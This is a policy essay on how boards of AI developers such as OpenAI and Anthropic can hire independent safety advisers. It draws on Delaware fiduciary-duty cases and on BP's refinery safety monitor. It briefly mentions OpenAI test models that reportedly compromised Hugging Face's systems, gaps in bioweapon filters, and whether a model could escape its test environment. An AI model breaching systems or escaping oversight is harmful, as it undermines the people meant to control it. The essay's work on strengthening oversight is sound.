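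*Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018) describes good faith as the most important requirement and the trickiest. Roughly, directors must honestly believe the advice and must not ignore reasons to doubt it. In the invented case of Model K, a director who knew that the safety group's only biologist had objected in writing could still vote for release, but could not claim to have relied in good faith on a summary that left the objection out.

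A director who relies on an outside expert must also reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's professional competence. This is easy to establish for an auditor or a lawyer, who holds a licence. No licence exists for judging dangerous AI capabilities, so directors would have to point to the expert's record and show that it is relevant to the question. Someone skilled at eliciting a model's abilities may not know whether a beginner could grow a pathogen from its instructions, and a board that relied on that person for both answers might be protected for only one.

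The company, or someone acting for it, must also have selected the expert with reasonable care. The statute does not require the directors to choose the expert themselves, but courts have criticised boards that left the choice to executives with a stake in the outcome.

Under *Brehm v. Eisner*, a Delaware Supreme Court decision of 2000, a stockholder can defeat the defence by showing that the directors did not in fact rely on the expert or that one of the statutory conditions was missing. The defence also fails if the issue was so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said, or if the decision amounted to waste or fraud. The case arose from Disney's contract with its president, Michael Ovitz, who left after 14 months with a package worth roughly $130 million. Disney's pay consultant later said that nobody had added up what such an early exit would cost. The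 court still held that, on the facts the stockholders had alleged, the directors were entitled to rely on him. The law can therefore protect directors whose expert missed the most important number, so a board that wants to get the decision right has to ask more of an adviser than section 141(e) requires.

In 2018, the Delaware courts ruled for directors of a company called DAVA who had reasonably relied on advice about a merger. But the law firm Skadden (2014) had warned that the phrase "fully protected" may overstate the protection directors have. A director might expect it to cover both money and reputation, and Skadden saw a gap in the protection after a 2014 ruling about an investment bank with a conflict of interest.

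*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the best-known case in which the defence failed. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, agreed to sell it for $55 a share. He called the directors together on a Saturday and spoke for about 20 minutes. They had no valuation study and no time to read the merger agreement. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, though he had not tried to value the company. They approved the sale after two hours. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves, even though they were experienced business people and the price was almost 50% higher than the shares had been trading for.

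The directors argued that section 141(e) protected them because they had relied on their officers. The court answered that a report must be pertinent to the decision, and that directors may rely on it in good faith but not blindly. Van Gorkom did not know the essential terms of the agreement, and the finance chief's work had addressed a different question.

The Model K note, four sentences sent less than two days before a launch, is uncomfortably similar to what Trans Union's directors got, though it is better because it rested on real work by people who knew the subject. Directors who asked a few questions and got straight answers would probably be safe in court, but they might still be wrong about the model.

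Section 141(e) also gives directors little reason to hire an adviser. Directors who rely on the company's own officers need only good faith, while those who rely on outsiders must also meet the conditions about competence and careful selection. A board that trusts management's summary can therefore, if anything, meet the statute's conditions more easily than one that pays for a second opinion. And since 1986, after the outcry over *Van Gorkom*, Delaware has let companies adopt a charter provision that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

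### The duty to watch for critical risks

Stockholders who accuse directors of failing to oversee the company must prove bad faith. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, they can do so by showing that the board made no effort to set up a system for reporting a central risk, or that it had such a system and consciously ignored its reports. For a long time, such claims almost never survived a motion to dismiss.

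*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made lawsuits against directors for failing to oversee a company more credible. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no procedure requiring management to report on it. Managers had received a string of bad test results, but the board's minutes didn't mention them. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and rejected the argument that Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations was enough.

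In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The complaint alleged that no board committee had specific responsibility for aircraft safety, that management reported on it irregularly and at its own discretion, and that internal safety complaints did not reach the directors. The court also allowed a claim to proceed that the board had ignored a warning by failing to investigate the first crash properly. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to have more directors with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety.

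A frontier AI developer could hardly argue that the safety of its models is a side issue. Anthropic's stated public purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI, and OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of stockholders' financial interests on safety issues. But a claim that either company has no reporting system, as in the Blue Bell case, would probably fail, because Anthropic sends its Risk Reports to the board and OpenAI has a safety committee. A claim that directors had dismissed a specific warning would be more dangerous to them.

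An adviser can make such a claim less or more likely to succeed, depending on how the board uses the advice. Directors who have questioned the evidence with expert help look diligent. But if the adviser writes that a test is unreliable and the board approves the release without discussing it, a plaintiff's lawyer will ask for the memo and use it as evidence against the directors. Some boards may prefer not to have such a memo. That is a bad reason to turn down an adviser, but a director who proposes one is likely to hear it.

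The two cases are also easy to overstate, because both rulings decided only whether a lawsuit could go ahead, and the court assumed that the stockholders' factual allegations were true. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a similar claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. The board had assigned cybersecurity to a committee, which did not report to the full board on the subject for more than two years. The judge thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith, and noted that the stockholders had not alleged that the company broke the law. Courts are more willing to act when directors let a company break a legal rule than when they misjudge a danger. In any case, the OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders to sue it, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general.

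No US rule appears to require an AI developer's board to retain a technical safety adviser. In *Van Gorkom*, the court expressly declined to require outside opinions even for the sale of a whole company. The nearest federal rule may be the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires listed companies to disclose how their boards oversee cyber risk and whether they use outside assessors, but does not require them to use any. The SEC also proposed requiring companies to disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise, but dropped the idea.

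### What the listing rules give other committees

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must give some board committees the powers that a safety committee would want. Rule 10A-3, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, lets an audit committee engage the independent lawyers and other advisers it thinks necessary for its duties and decide how much funding is appropriate to pay them. Management has no say in either decision, and the company must provide the funding.

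Rule 10C-1, from 2012, does much the same for the committee that sets executives' pay. The committee can hire an adviser in its sole discretion, and is directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing that adviser. Before choosing one, it must consider six things:

- what other services the adviser's firm provides to the company;
- how much of the firm's revenue comes from the company;
- the firm's policies for preventing conflicts of interest;
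- any business or personal relationship between the adviser and a member of the committee;
- any shares in the company that the adviser owns;
- any business or personal relationship between the adviser or the firm and the company's executives.

The committee only has to consider these six factors, and may still hire an adviser who does badly on all of them. The list would still be a good start for a safety committee. The question about revenue is harder in AI than in executive pay, though, because an organisation that evaluates frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, while a pay consultancy can have hundreds.

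Neither rule mentions safety committees. A listed company's safety committee may therefore have to ask management for the money to hire an expert on bioweapons, even though another of the company's committees has a guaranteed right to hire an expert on bonuses. This seems to be a historical accident, since Congress ordered the first rule after a wave of accounting fraud and the second after the financial crisis.

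Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, is now subject to at least some of these rules. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a "controlled company" because a vehicle belonging to its co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Rule 10C-1 does not apply to controlled companies, but Rule 10A-3 does. Anthropic's audit committee must therefore be able to hire and pay advisers, but no listing rule requires the company to give any other committee the same right.

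It is unclear whether Anthropic has gone further by choice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviews the 33 exhibits to the original filing, which include bylaws, financing contracts and the trust agreement but no committee charter. The missing charter is weak evidence, because listed companies usually put their charters on their websites. The prospectus also leaves it uncertain who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board.

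A listed developer's board can work around this fairly simply by adding model safety to the audit committee's duties. The rights in Rule 10A-3 should then extend to advisers on that subject. But audit committees are busy, and companies choose their members for their grasp of accounts. Copying the rule's wording into the safety committee's own charter would be better. OpenAI would have to do this voluntarily while its shares remain unlisted.

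### What one director can demand

Under section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law, any director, even one who cannot win a board vote, may examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper, whereas stockholders who want internal records generally have to prove that their purpose is proper.

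This right would cover existing files, such as the two omitted studies in the Model K example. It does not clearly entitle a director to interview staff or have them run a new test. The court can attach conditions to an inspection, and under *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) a company can withhold some legally privileged material from a director who is openly in dispute with it. The provision on stockholders expressly lets them send a lawyer or other agent to inspect, but the one on directors does not mention agents, so a director may be unable to bring an adviser without the company's agreement. Even a quick lawsuit takes weeks, so it would not be resolved before Thursday's launch.

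Kolter and Christiano are directors only of OpenAI's nonprofit, so section 220(d) on its face gives them access to the nonprofit's records but not the company's. They have to rely on contracts for access to the company's records, including the evaluation files.

### Contractual rights at OpenAI and Anthropic

Paragraph 13 of the memorandum is the most useful of these for OpenAI's nonprofit. It provides for free personnel and resources, including models and advanced research, as far as the nonprofit reasonably requires them, but the arrangements must preserve the value of the intellectual property. If the two sides cannot agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent.

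That is an unusually strong term. In most disputes about access, management can win by delaying, but here the body that asks for help also decides whether its request is reasonable. The term has two weaknesses as a basis for appointing an adviser. First, the company must provide services and resources, mostly its own, and the text does not clearly oblige it to pay an outsider or let one in. The fee may not matter much, since the nonprofit owns 26% of OpenAI and could pay an adviser itself. The second, more serious weakness is that the nonprofit's full board has the deciding vote, not the SSC. If the SSC wanted something the company did not want to give, it would first have to persuade the nonprofit's other directors, many of whom also sit on the company's board.

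The parties wrote a clearer clause in paragraph 20, which lets the Attorney General decide "in his/her sole discretion" whether to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the paragraph covers only four kinds of corporate change, and releasing a model is not one of them. The memorandum has no equivalent clause for the SSC.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes an agreement that gives Anthropic's trustees the right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse on certain grounds, for example to keep customers' data private, or because a request would cost a clearly unreasonable amount or plainly take more work than it is worth to the Trust. Its three writers were Anthropic's outside counsel in designing the Trust, so they knew the documents well but were not neutral about them.

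The cost exception should rarely defeat a request for an expert. Anthropic's share sale was designed to raise at least $56 billion for the company, before the underwriters' cut, so it would be hard to call a few specialists' fees clearly unreasonable. Confidentiality is a more likely obstacle, because the records of how people misuse a model are often customers' conversations. The company could also question whether a review of one release serves the Trust's purpose. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The terms may have changed since Morley and colleagues described them in 2023, so anyone relying on the right should check the agreement that Anthropic filed with its prospectus.

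### What a committee charter needs

A safety committee can avoid most of these arguments if its charter settles them in advance. The wording below borrows from Rule 10A-3 and paragraphs 13 and 20 of the memorandum.

> The Committee may retain, instruct and dismiss technical, security, scientific and legal advisers in its sole discretion, without the approval of management or the full Board. The Company shall pay the fees and expenses that the Committee approves. At the start of each year, the Company shall set aside $[amount] for them, which the Committee may draw on by written instruction from its chair. Officers and employees shall give an adviser the documents, interviews and access to systems that the Committee requests. An officer who objects shall send the Committee written reasons within one working day. The Committee shall then decide whether the request is reasonable, and its decision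 is binding. Advisers report to the Committee alone, and management may not see or comment on their work until the Committee agrees.

A board committee with a right to "appropriate funding" still depends on the company's finance department to approve the adviser as a new supplier and pay the invoices, and an adviser who is paid late may become less available. The committee should therefore have money set aside in advance, enough to cover an emergency, so that it doesn't have to ask the company's managers for more during a dispute with them.

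Management's lawyers will most want to remove the phrase "Its decision controls". They have a fair point about material that the law or a customer contract forbids the company to share, and the charter can exempt it. But an exemption for anything "commercially sensitive" would cover nearly everything an adviser needs to read.

A charter is usually a board resolution, so a majority of directors can repeal it at the next meeting. OpenAI's nonprofit has two ways to make repeal harder. It must already warn the Attorney General of material changes to the SSC's authority, and that duty would cover a power to hire advisers if the SSC were given one. Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the company also cannot amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines without the nonprofit's written approval. If those guidelines contained the duty to pay advisers and admit them, the company could not remove it without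 that approval.

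## Choosing the adviser: lessons from special committees and board counsel

A committee with the power and money to hire an adviser can still pick the wrong one. Delaware judges have examined for decades how directors choose lawyers and bankers for deals in which someone at the company has a conflict of interest, and their opinions describe the mistakes in unusual detail.

### Why conflicted deals go to a special committee

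Suppose a company's controlling shareholder wants the company to buy another business he owns. He gains from a high price, and directors who work for him are badly placed to argue for a low one. Boards often respond by forming a special committee, a temporary group of independent directors who consider the deal on behalf of the company and its other shareholders. *Special Negotiating Committees* (2007), a guide for companies' general counsel, warns that a board that mishandles such conflicts risks a lawsuit. The committee usually hires its own lawyers and bankers, because the company's regular ones take instructions from management and want to keep the work.

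If a shareholder sues, the court may apply the entire fairness test. The judge looks at the price and at how the two sides reached it, including who proposed the deal, who negotiated it and what the directors knew. The defendants normally have to prove that the deal was fair. Under the law before 2025, a committee that had worked well could shift that burden to the plaintiff, so judges assessed its work by looking at the members' ties, their powers, their choice of advisers and how hard they had bargained.

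### Tremont: advisers from the other side's circle

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Kahn v. Tremont Corp* (1997) concerned three companies influenced by Harold Simmons. A trust for his family owned 90% of Valhi, which owned most of NL Industries, a maker of white pigment, and 44% of Tremont, a titanium producer. In autumn 1991 Valhi wanted to sell 7.8 million NL shares by the end of the year, partly to save about $11.8 million in tax. The investment bank Salomon Brothers had told Valhi to expect a discount of at least 20% on the market price because the shares would be hard to resell. Valhi offered the shares to Tremont instead.

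Tremont's board referred the offer to three outside directors, all of whom had earned money from work for Simmons or his companies. The committee's chairman, Avy Stein, had worked for a year as a consultant to NL at $10,000 a month and had collected $325,000 in bonuses. Stein recommended the committee's financial adviser, which belonged to the same banking group as his employer, and the group had earned large fees from Simmons's companies. Tremont's general counsel, who held the same post at NL, suggested the committee's lawyer and then checked that lawyer for conflicts of interest. The chief executive of both companies signed the financial adviser's contract.

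The directors also made little use of the advisers they had. One director was in Europe and attended no meetings, and another skipped the review sessions, so only Stein heard the advisers discuss what NL and Valhi had presented. The bankers relied on NL's forecast of pigment prices. A director asked for an independent forecast, but the committee voted before reading it. The independent forecast seems to have supported NL's, which proved too optimistic, so reading it might not have helped. Tremont paid $11.75 a share, about $92 million in all, which was 8% below the market price, and got some added rights that made the shares easier to resell.

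The trial judge wrote that the choice of advisers "doesn't give comfort; it raises questions", but found that the advisers had met their professional obligations and that the deal was fair. The Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two, holding that the committee had been neither independent nor properly informed. It awarded no damages and sent the case back for a new ruling on fairness, with the burden of proof on the defendants.

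The court also said that Valhi had no duty to reveal what Salomon had told it. The question was whether an informed committee should have found out about the discount itself. Stein's committee was poorly placed to do so because its bankers had reasons to keep Simmons happy and two of its directors were absent.

### Southern Peru: good advisers, narrow instructions

Southern Peru Copper's directors got a much worse result despite hiring much better advisers. Southern Peru was a mining company listed in New York, and Grupo Mexico owned 54% of it. In 2004 Grupo Mexico asked Southern Peru to buy Minera, a Mexican mining company that Grupo Mexico owned almost entirely, for about $3.1 billion in Southern Peru shares. The board formed a special committee, which hired Goldman Sachs, the law firm Latham & Watkins and a specialist mining consultancy. The consultants visited Minera's mines and adjusted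 its management's projections, which lowered Goldman's estimates of Minera's value.

In June Goldman told the committee that Southern Peru would be giving up $3.1 billion in shares for Minera, a company worth no more than $1.7 billion. It never showed the committee that comparison again. Twelve days later, it presented an estimate that Southern Peru was worth about $2.1 billion, although the stock market valued it at $3.2 billion. If Southern Peru's shares were overpriced, paying with them looked less expensive. The committee began to value the two companies relative to each other instead of asking what Minera was worth in cash. In October the committee approved a price of $3.1 billion, and Goldman supplied a written opinion that the deal was fair.

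Chancellor Leo Strine, whose opinion appears in Southern Copper Corporation's *Form 8-K* (2011), accepted that the committee's members were competent and had met often. He traced much of the trouble to the board's instructions, which authorised them only to "evaluate" the proposal and did not expressly let them negotiate or look for alternatives. They negotiated anyway, but with little confidence that they were allowed to. Strine thought they had fallen into a "controlled mindset", in which they looked for ways to justify Grupo Mexico's deal and never suggested, for example, that Grupo Mexico buy Southern Peru instead.

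One member also worked for a shareholder that wanted to sell its stake in Southern Peru, and the deal promised to make selling easier. Strine did not think the member had acted in bad faith, but thought this incentive had made him less willing to say no. Goldman's lawyers raised the problem on the morning of the vote, after he had spent months negotiating. He abstained, but by then it made little difference.

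The deal closed in April 2005, more than five months after the committee approved it. By then, the shares Southern Peru was handing over had risen in value to $3.75 billion, and the company had beaten the 2004 earnings forecast in Goldman's analysis by 37%. The committee did not ask Goldman to redo its work. One member called Goldman to ask whether anything had happened to make the deal unfair, and a banker there told him no.

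Strine ruled that the deal was unfair whichever side had the burden of proof. In October 2011 he awarded more than $1.2 billion before interest, and he raised the award that December, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Grants $1.2 Billion Judgment for Breach of Fiduciary Duties* (2011). The Supreme Court upheld the final award of $1.347 billion, or $2.03 billion with interest, according to Justia's *Americas Mining Corp. v. Theriault Southern Copper Corp*. The judgment was against Grupo Mexico's subsidiary and the directors linked to it. Strine had already dismissed the committee's members from the case because the plaintiff had no evidence that they were disloyal and the company's charter protected them from paying damages for carelessness.

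Directors of an AI developer could make a similar mistake with a good technical adviser. Suppose the adviser finds that a model exceeds the company's own risk threshold, and management replies that the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. That comparison may be legitimate, but directors should be suspicious if anyone proposes a new standard just after a model has failed the old one. Writing down the adviser's question before the results arrive would make such a change harder to miss.

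### What the 2025 law rewards

Before 2025, a controlling shareholder gained little in court from using a committee alone. In *Southern Peru*, the Delaware Supreme Court called the benefit of shifting the burden of proof "modest", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms $2 Billion Damages Award* (2012), though it still considered committees critical to showing a fair process. In *Match Group*, the court held that a controller who wanted to avoid a fairness review needed both an independent committee and the approval of the minority shareholders. The legislature essentially undid that decision in March 2025, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*. Either approval is now enough, unless the controller is taking the company private. The Supreme Court upheld the new law in *Rutledge v. Clearway*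 in February 2026, according to Sidley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a committee's approval can now rule out damages and court orders against the controller and the directors. This makes committees much more attractive, but it may do less to improve the advice they get. The board must give the committee express authority to negotiate and reject the deal, so Southern Peru's narrow mandate would not qualify. At least two disinterested directors must serve on the committee, and they must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. The section does not require them to have advisers, let alone independent ones. A plaintiff could still use a choice like Stein's as evidence of gross negligence, but gross negligence is harder to prove than a committee's failure to bargain well.

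The change gives an AI developer little legal reason to hire a safety adviser. Section 144 protects deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a conflict, and an ordinary model release is not such a deal, even if executives expect to profit from it. A safety committee that copies special committees' practice would have to do so to make better decisions.

### OpenAI's review of Altman's dismissal

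OpenAI has used a special committee with its own outside counsel. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, and removed its chair, Greg Brockman, from the board. Hundreds of employees signed a letter seeking the return of both men, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

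OpenAI's new board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee an independent review, without D'Angelo, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman. They interviewed several leading law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. This was a better way to choose than Tremont's. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI had reinstated him before the review began, so a damning report would have called into question an arrangement they were part of.

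WilmerHale reviewed the events surrounding Altman's dismissal, reading more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and advisers to the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had explained its reasons accurately and acted within its powers, but had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The committee endorsed the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

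OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) reported that OpenAI had not published the investigation report. Critics complained that the public had received only a summary that largely cleared the company's leaders. The complaint seems fair because outsiders cannot check whether the summary reflects what the firm found, although witnesses may speak more freely if they expect privacy. OpenAI's account describes several briefings to the committee but does not mention a written report, so it is unclear how much there was to publish. Three years later, Stokel-Walker wrote that the precise dynamics of the dismissal remained contested.

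WilmerHale's lawyers concluded that safety concerns had not driven the directors' decision. That is a finding about the directors' motives, and it does not establish whether OpenAI's products were safe. People who know how to test models would have to determine that.

### The Delaware Attorney General's banker

Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure in October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyse it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware law makes her the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. One of her aims was to ensure that the nonprofit got a fair financial deal.

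This is a useful precedent for an overseer who does not want to rely on the company's numbers. But Moelis was answering a question that investment banks routinely answer, and the announcement does not include the bank's conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether its work changed the terms. The announcement also does not name a machine-learning or security expert who advised Jennings on the safety commitments she obtained.

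### Where the comparison weakens

A special committee usually considers one deal and then disbands, but a safety committee may review another model within months. Its adviser therefore has time to grow friendly with management and a reason to want the next assignment. But repeat assignments also let directors compare the adviser's predictions about one model with what happened after its release.

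Deals also have a price that other people can check. Valuation is far from exact, and Goldman's June 2004 estimates for Minera ranged from $227 million to $3.05 billion, depending on the method and assumptions. But Southern Peru's shares traded every day, so a judge could estimate the overpayment years later. A safety assessment has no such benchmark, and later events may not show who was right. If a model that the adviser called dangerous does no harm, that could mean the adviser was wrong or the company was lucky.

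As the seller of the shares, Valhi could keep Salomon's opinion to itself. Management is not the board's counterparty in the same way when a safety decision is made, and executives owe their board candour. An adviser who treats staff as hostile sellers will probably learn less from them.

The supply of experts is a harder problem. Tremont could have hired many banks that had never worked for Simmons. Far fewer people have tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. A safety committee that insisted on advisers with no ties at all might end up with people who know little about the subject.

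At Tremont and Southern Peru, directors let people with a stake in the deal choose the advisers, missed meetings or accepted instructions that were too narrow. These mistakes had little to do with how easy the assets were to value. They are probably more dangerous in AI safety, because directors who cannot check an answer against a market price depend more on the person who gives it.

### Drawing up the list

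The committee's chair should draw up the list of candidates, with suggestions from every independent director and from outsiders such as university departments and government testing bodies. Five or six names should be enough to give the committee a real choice. Management should not be able to add or remove names.

The company's general counsel can still help by listing everything the company has paid each candidate. A lawyer the committee has chosen should then compare that list with the candidates' own disclosures. At Tremont, the general counsel both recommended a lawyer and cleared him of conflicts, which made the check almost worthless.

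Directors should recuse themselves from assessing candidates from their own professional circles. Paul Christiano would be an excellent judge of technical candidates for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but he founded the Alignment Research Center, so other members should assess anyone who works there.

### Ties that disqualify

The SEC's six factors for pay advisers and Anthropic's criteria for its reviewers are good starting points, but a committee needs to decide in advance which ties rule a candidate out. Otherwise it will be tempted to make exceptions for people it likes. These rules would be reasonable:

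| Tie | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| The candidate, their firm or someone in their household owns shares or options in the developer | Disqualify until they sell; broad index funds don't count |
| The candidate has worked for the company or its management in the past three years, or is discussing a future job there | Disqualify |
| The candidate has a close family or personal relationship with an executive | Disqualify |
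| The candidate works for a competing developer or owns shares in one | Disqualify |
| The candidate helped to design the test or safeguard in question | Disqualify for that question |
| The candidate worked for the company more than three years ago, or has published research with its staff | Disclose; the committee decides and records its reasons |
| The candidate has strong public views on AI risk | Disclose; accept if the candidate can name evidence that would change their mind |

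Three years is somewhat arbitrary, but two would be too short. Stein's consulting job at NL had ended about two years before the Tremont deal, so a two-year rule might not have excluded him. For ties that the table doesn't cover, the committee can borrow the Delaware Code's test for directors, which is whether a relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity" of their judgement.

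The rule on shares will exclude some excellent people. Former employees of a developer often hold its stock, and they may not be able to sell it quickly if, like OpenAI's, it is unlisted. The committee could still interview them for facts, as long as someone without shares interprets the answers.

If nobody passes every test, the committee could appoint two people with different weaknesses. One might be a former employee who left four years ago and has sold all their shares, and the other a safety engineer from another industry who knows less about models but has no friends at the company. Each should write down a view before seeing the other's, or the engineer will probably defer to the former employee, who knows more about AI.

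### The mix of skills

The adviser should usually be a small team, because machine learning and security are different specialties. One member should have run capability evaluations on recent frontier models and know how weak elicitation can hide an ability. Someone who has only read about evaluations may not notice that a model was tested without its search tools. Another member should have professional experience breaking into computer systems or defending them. That person should be able to judge whether a model could escape its test environment or an intruder could steal its weights, the files that contain the trained model.

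The committee should choose the lead adviser to suit each decision. A security expert should lead on a model like OpenAI's Astra, whose main danger is its hacking ability. For the hypothetical Model K, a machine-learning expert could lead, but only alongside a biologist who has done laboratory work with pathogens. The committee can keep such specialists on call.

Southern Peru's committee used a version of this arrangement when it hired mining consultants to help its bankers at Goldman. Goldman suggested candidates and the committee chose among them, which seems a sensible way to find specialists whom directors don't know. A committee that does this should run the same conflict checks on the specialists as on the lead adviser.

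### Testing the candidates

Reputation is a poor guide in a field this young, so the committee should give each finalist a paid day of work. Finalists could review a short summary for directors and the longer file behind it, both about an invented model, with several faults planted in the file. The Model K papers would suit this test. A good candidate should notice the two missing biology studies, ask which tools the tested version had, and say what they cannot judge from the file. A finalist who misses the studies should fail, even if their report is well written.

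Finalists should also get a second file in which the evidence is sound. Without it, the committee could hire somebody who objects to everything, and such an adviser is as useless to directors as one who approves everything. An academic or a retired evaluator with no ties to the finalists can write both files and set the marking scheme before anyone sits the test.

Each finalist should then explain their findings to the directors in ten minutes, without jargon. One director should play an impatient executive and argue against a finding that is correct. Candidates should change their minds if they hear new evidence, but one who softens the finding because the executive sounds confident may do the same before a real launch.

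When checking references, the committee should ask each finalist for an example of advice that a client didn't want to hear, and then call that client. Some of this work will be confidential, but a candidate who can't offer any example, even without names, has probably never had to give a client unwelcome advice.

The committee's chair, rather than the chief executive, should sign the contract with the chosen adviser. The contract should let the adviser recommend alternatives, such as a delay or a release to fewer customers, so that the committee isn't limited to accepting or rejecting management's plan. It should also require the adviser to review its advice if the evidence changes before the launch. For Model K, the adviser would have to read the new biology results on Monday, before the model is released.

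## Setting up a standing role: lessons from oil, mining and nuclear power

Directors also have to decide how long to keep an adviser. The special committees in Delaware's merger cases needed advice on one deal, but companies that run refineries, mine-waste dams and nuclear reactors have kept outside experts for years. BP is the most useful example because its experts reported to directors, while those in mining and nuclear power usually report to executives.

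### BP's monitor after Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an outside panel. Former secretary of state James Baker chaired the eleven-member panel. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, studied how the company managed safety at its five US refineries.

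BP's chief executive chose the panel's members and judged whether they were independent enough, which was a weak basis for independence. But the panel's charter gave it some protection. Only a majority of the panel could remove a member, and only for good cause. BP could comment on the draft and request factual corrections, but the panel controlled the final text.

The panel found that BP had mostly used injury rates to measure process safety, which is the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. Injury rates mainly capture falls, cuts and other common accidents, and a refinery can have few of those while its pipes corrode. Staff also combined the refineries' figures before they formally reached the head of the refining and marketing business, so nobody could see from them how any one refinery was doing. BP's directors relied on information from management,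 and the panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well the safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

Directors of an AI developer could make the same mistake. The share of ordinary conversations in which a model gives a harmful answer is easy to measure, but directors could watch it fall for years without learning whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen.

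The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. The monitor would report to the board annually on how far BP had carried out the panel's recommendations, and the board would publish the report. BP would supply technical support and experts, and the board would work out a process for keeping the monitor independent. Separately, the panel told the directors to assess what help they needed to challenge management's account of safety. A monitor who checks whether the company has kept its promises does not necessarily give directors that help, because the promises may be inadequate.

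BP's board appointed L. Duane Wilson as monitor in May 2007, according to Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). Wilson was a retired vice president of the oil company ConocoPhillips and had sat on the Baker Panel. He reported to the chair of the board's safety committee, which was to publish its own report based on his assessment. He knew what the panel's recommendations were for because he had helped to write them, but that also made him not the best person to notice gaps in them.

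### A disaster outside the remit

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. Wilson had been in his post for almost three years, but his job covered US refineries, not offshore wells.

Wilson's remit came from the previous accident. BP had asked the Baker Panel to examine its US refineries because one of them had exploded, and Wilson monitored the recommendations the panel wrote for those refineries. Yet the panel had criticised BP for failing to apply the lessons of accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 to its US refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes a similar failure. BP had developed a stronger system for managing risk after Texas City, but the Macondo well did not benefit from it.

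The directors were poorly equipped to notice the gap. When the well blew out, no independent member of the safety committee had a professional background in offshore drilling. The committee received a quarterly set of safety indicators called the Orange Book, which BP had introduced after hiring Wilson. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought the indicators were limited, and that directors without the right experience might depend entirely on a BP employee to tell them what was missing.

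A wider remit might not have saved the rig, because one person could not have followed every well BP drilled, and someone who understands refineries may not understand drilling. The same investigators pointed to Pike River Coal in New Zealand, where the chair of the safety committee knew iron mining well but had no experience of coal. BP eventually divided the work between two experts. Carl Sandlin covered Upstream, the part of the company that finds and produces oil and gas. By 2014 Wilson covered the worldwide Downstream business, which includes refining.

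An AI developer that hires an adviser only to review releases could repeat BP's mistake. The OpenAI models that compromised Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still under test, and the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters affected exchanges with contractors. The adviser's contract could deal with this in two sentences:

> The adviser may examine any activity of the company that could cause severe harm, including training, testing, internal use and work by contractors. At least twice a year, the adviser shall give the committee a list of such activities that no independent expert has examined.

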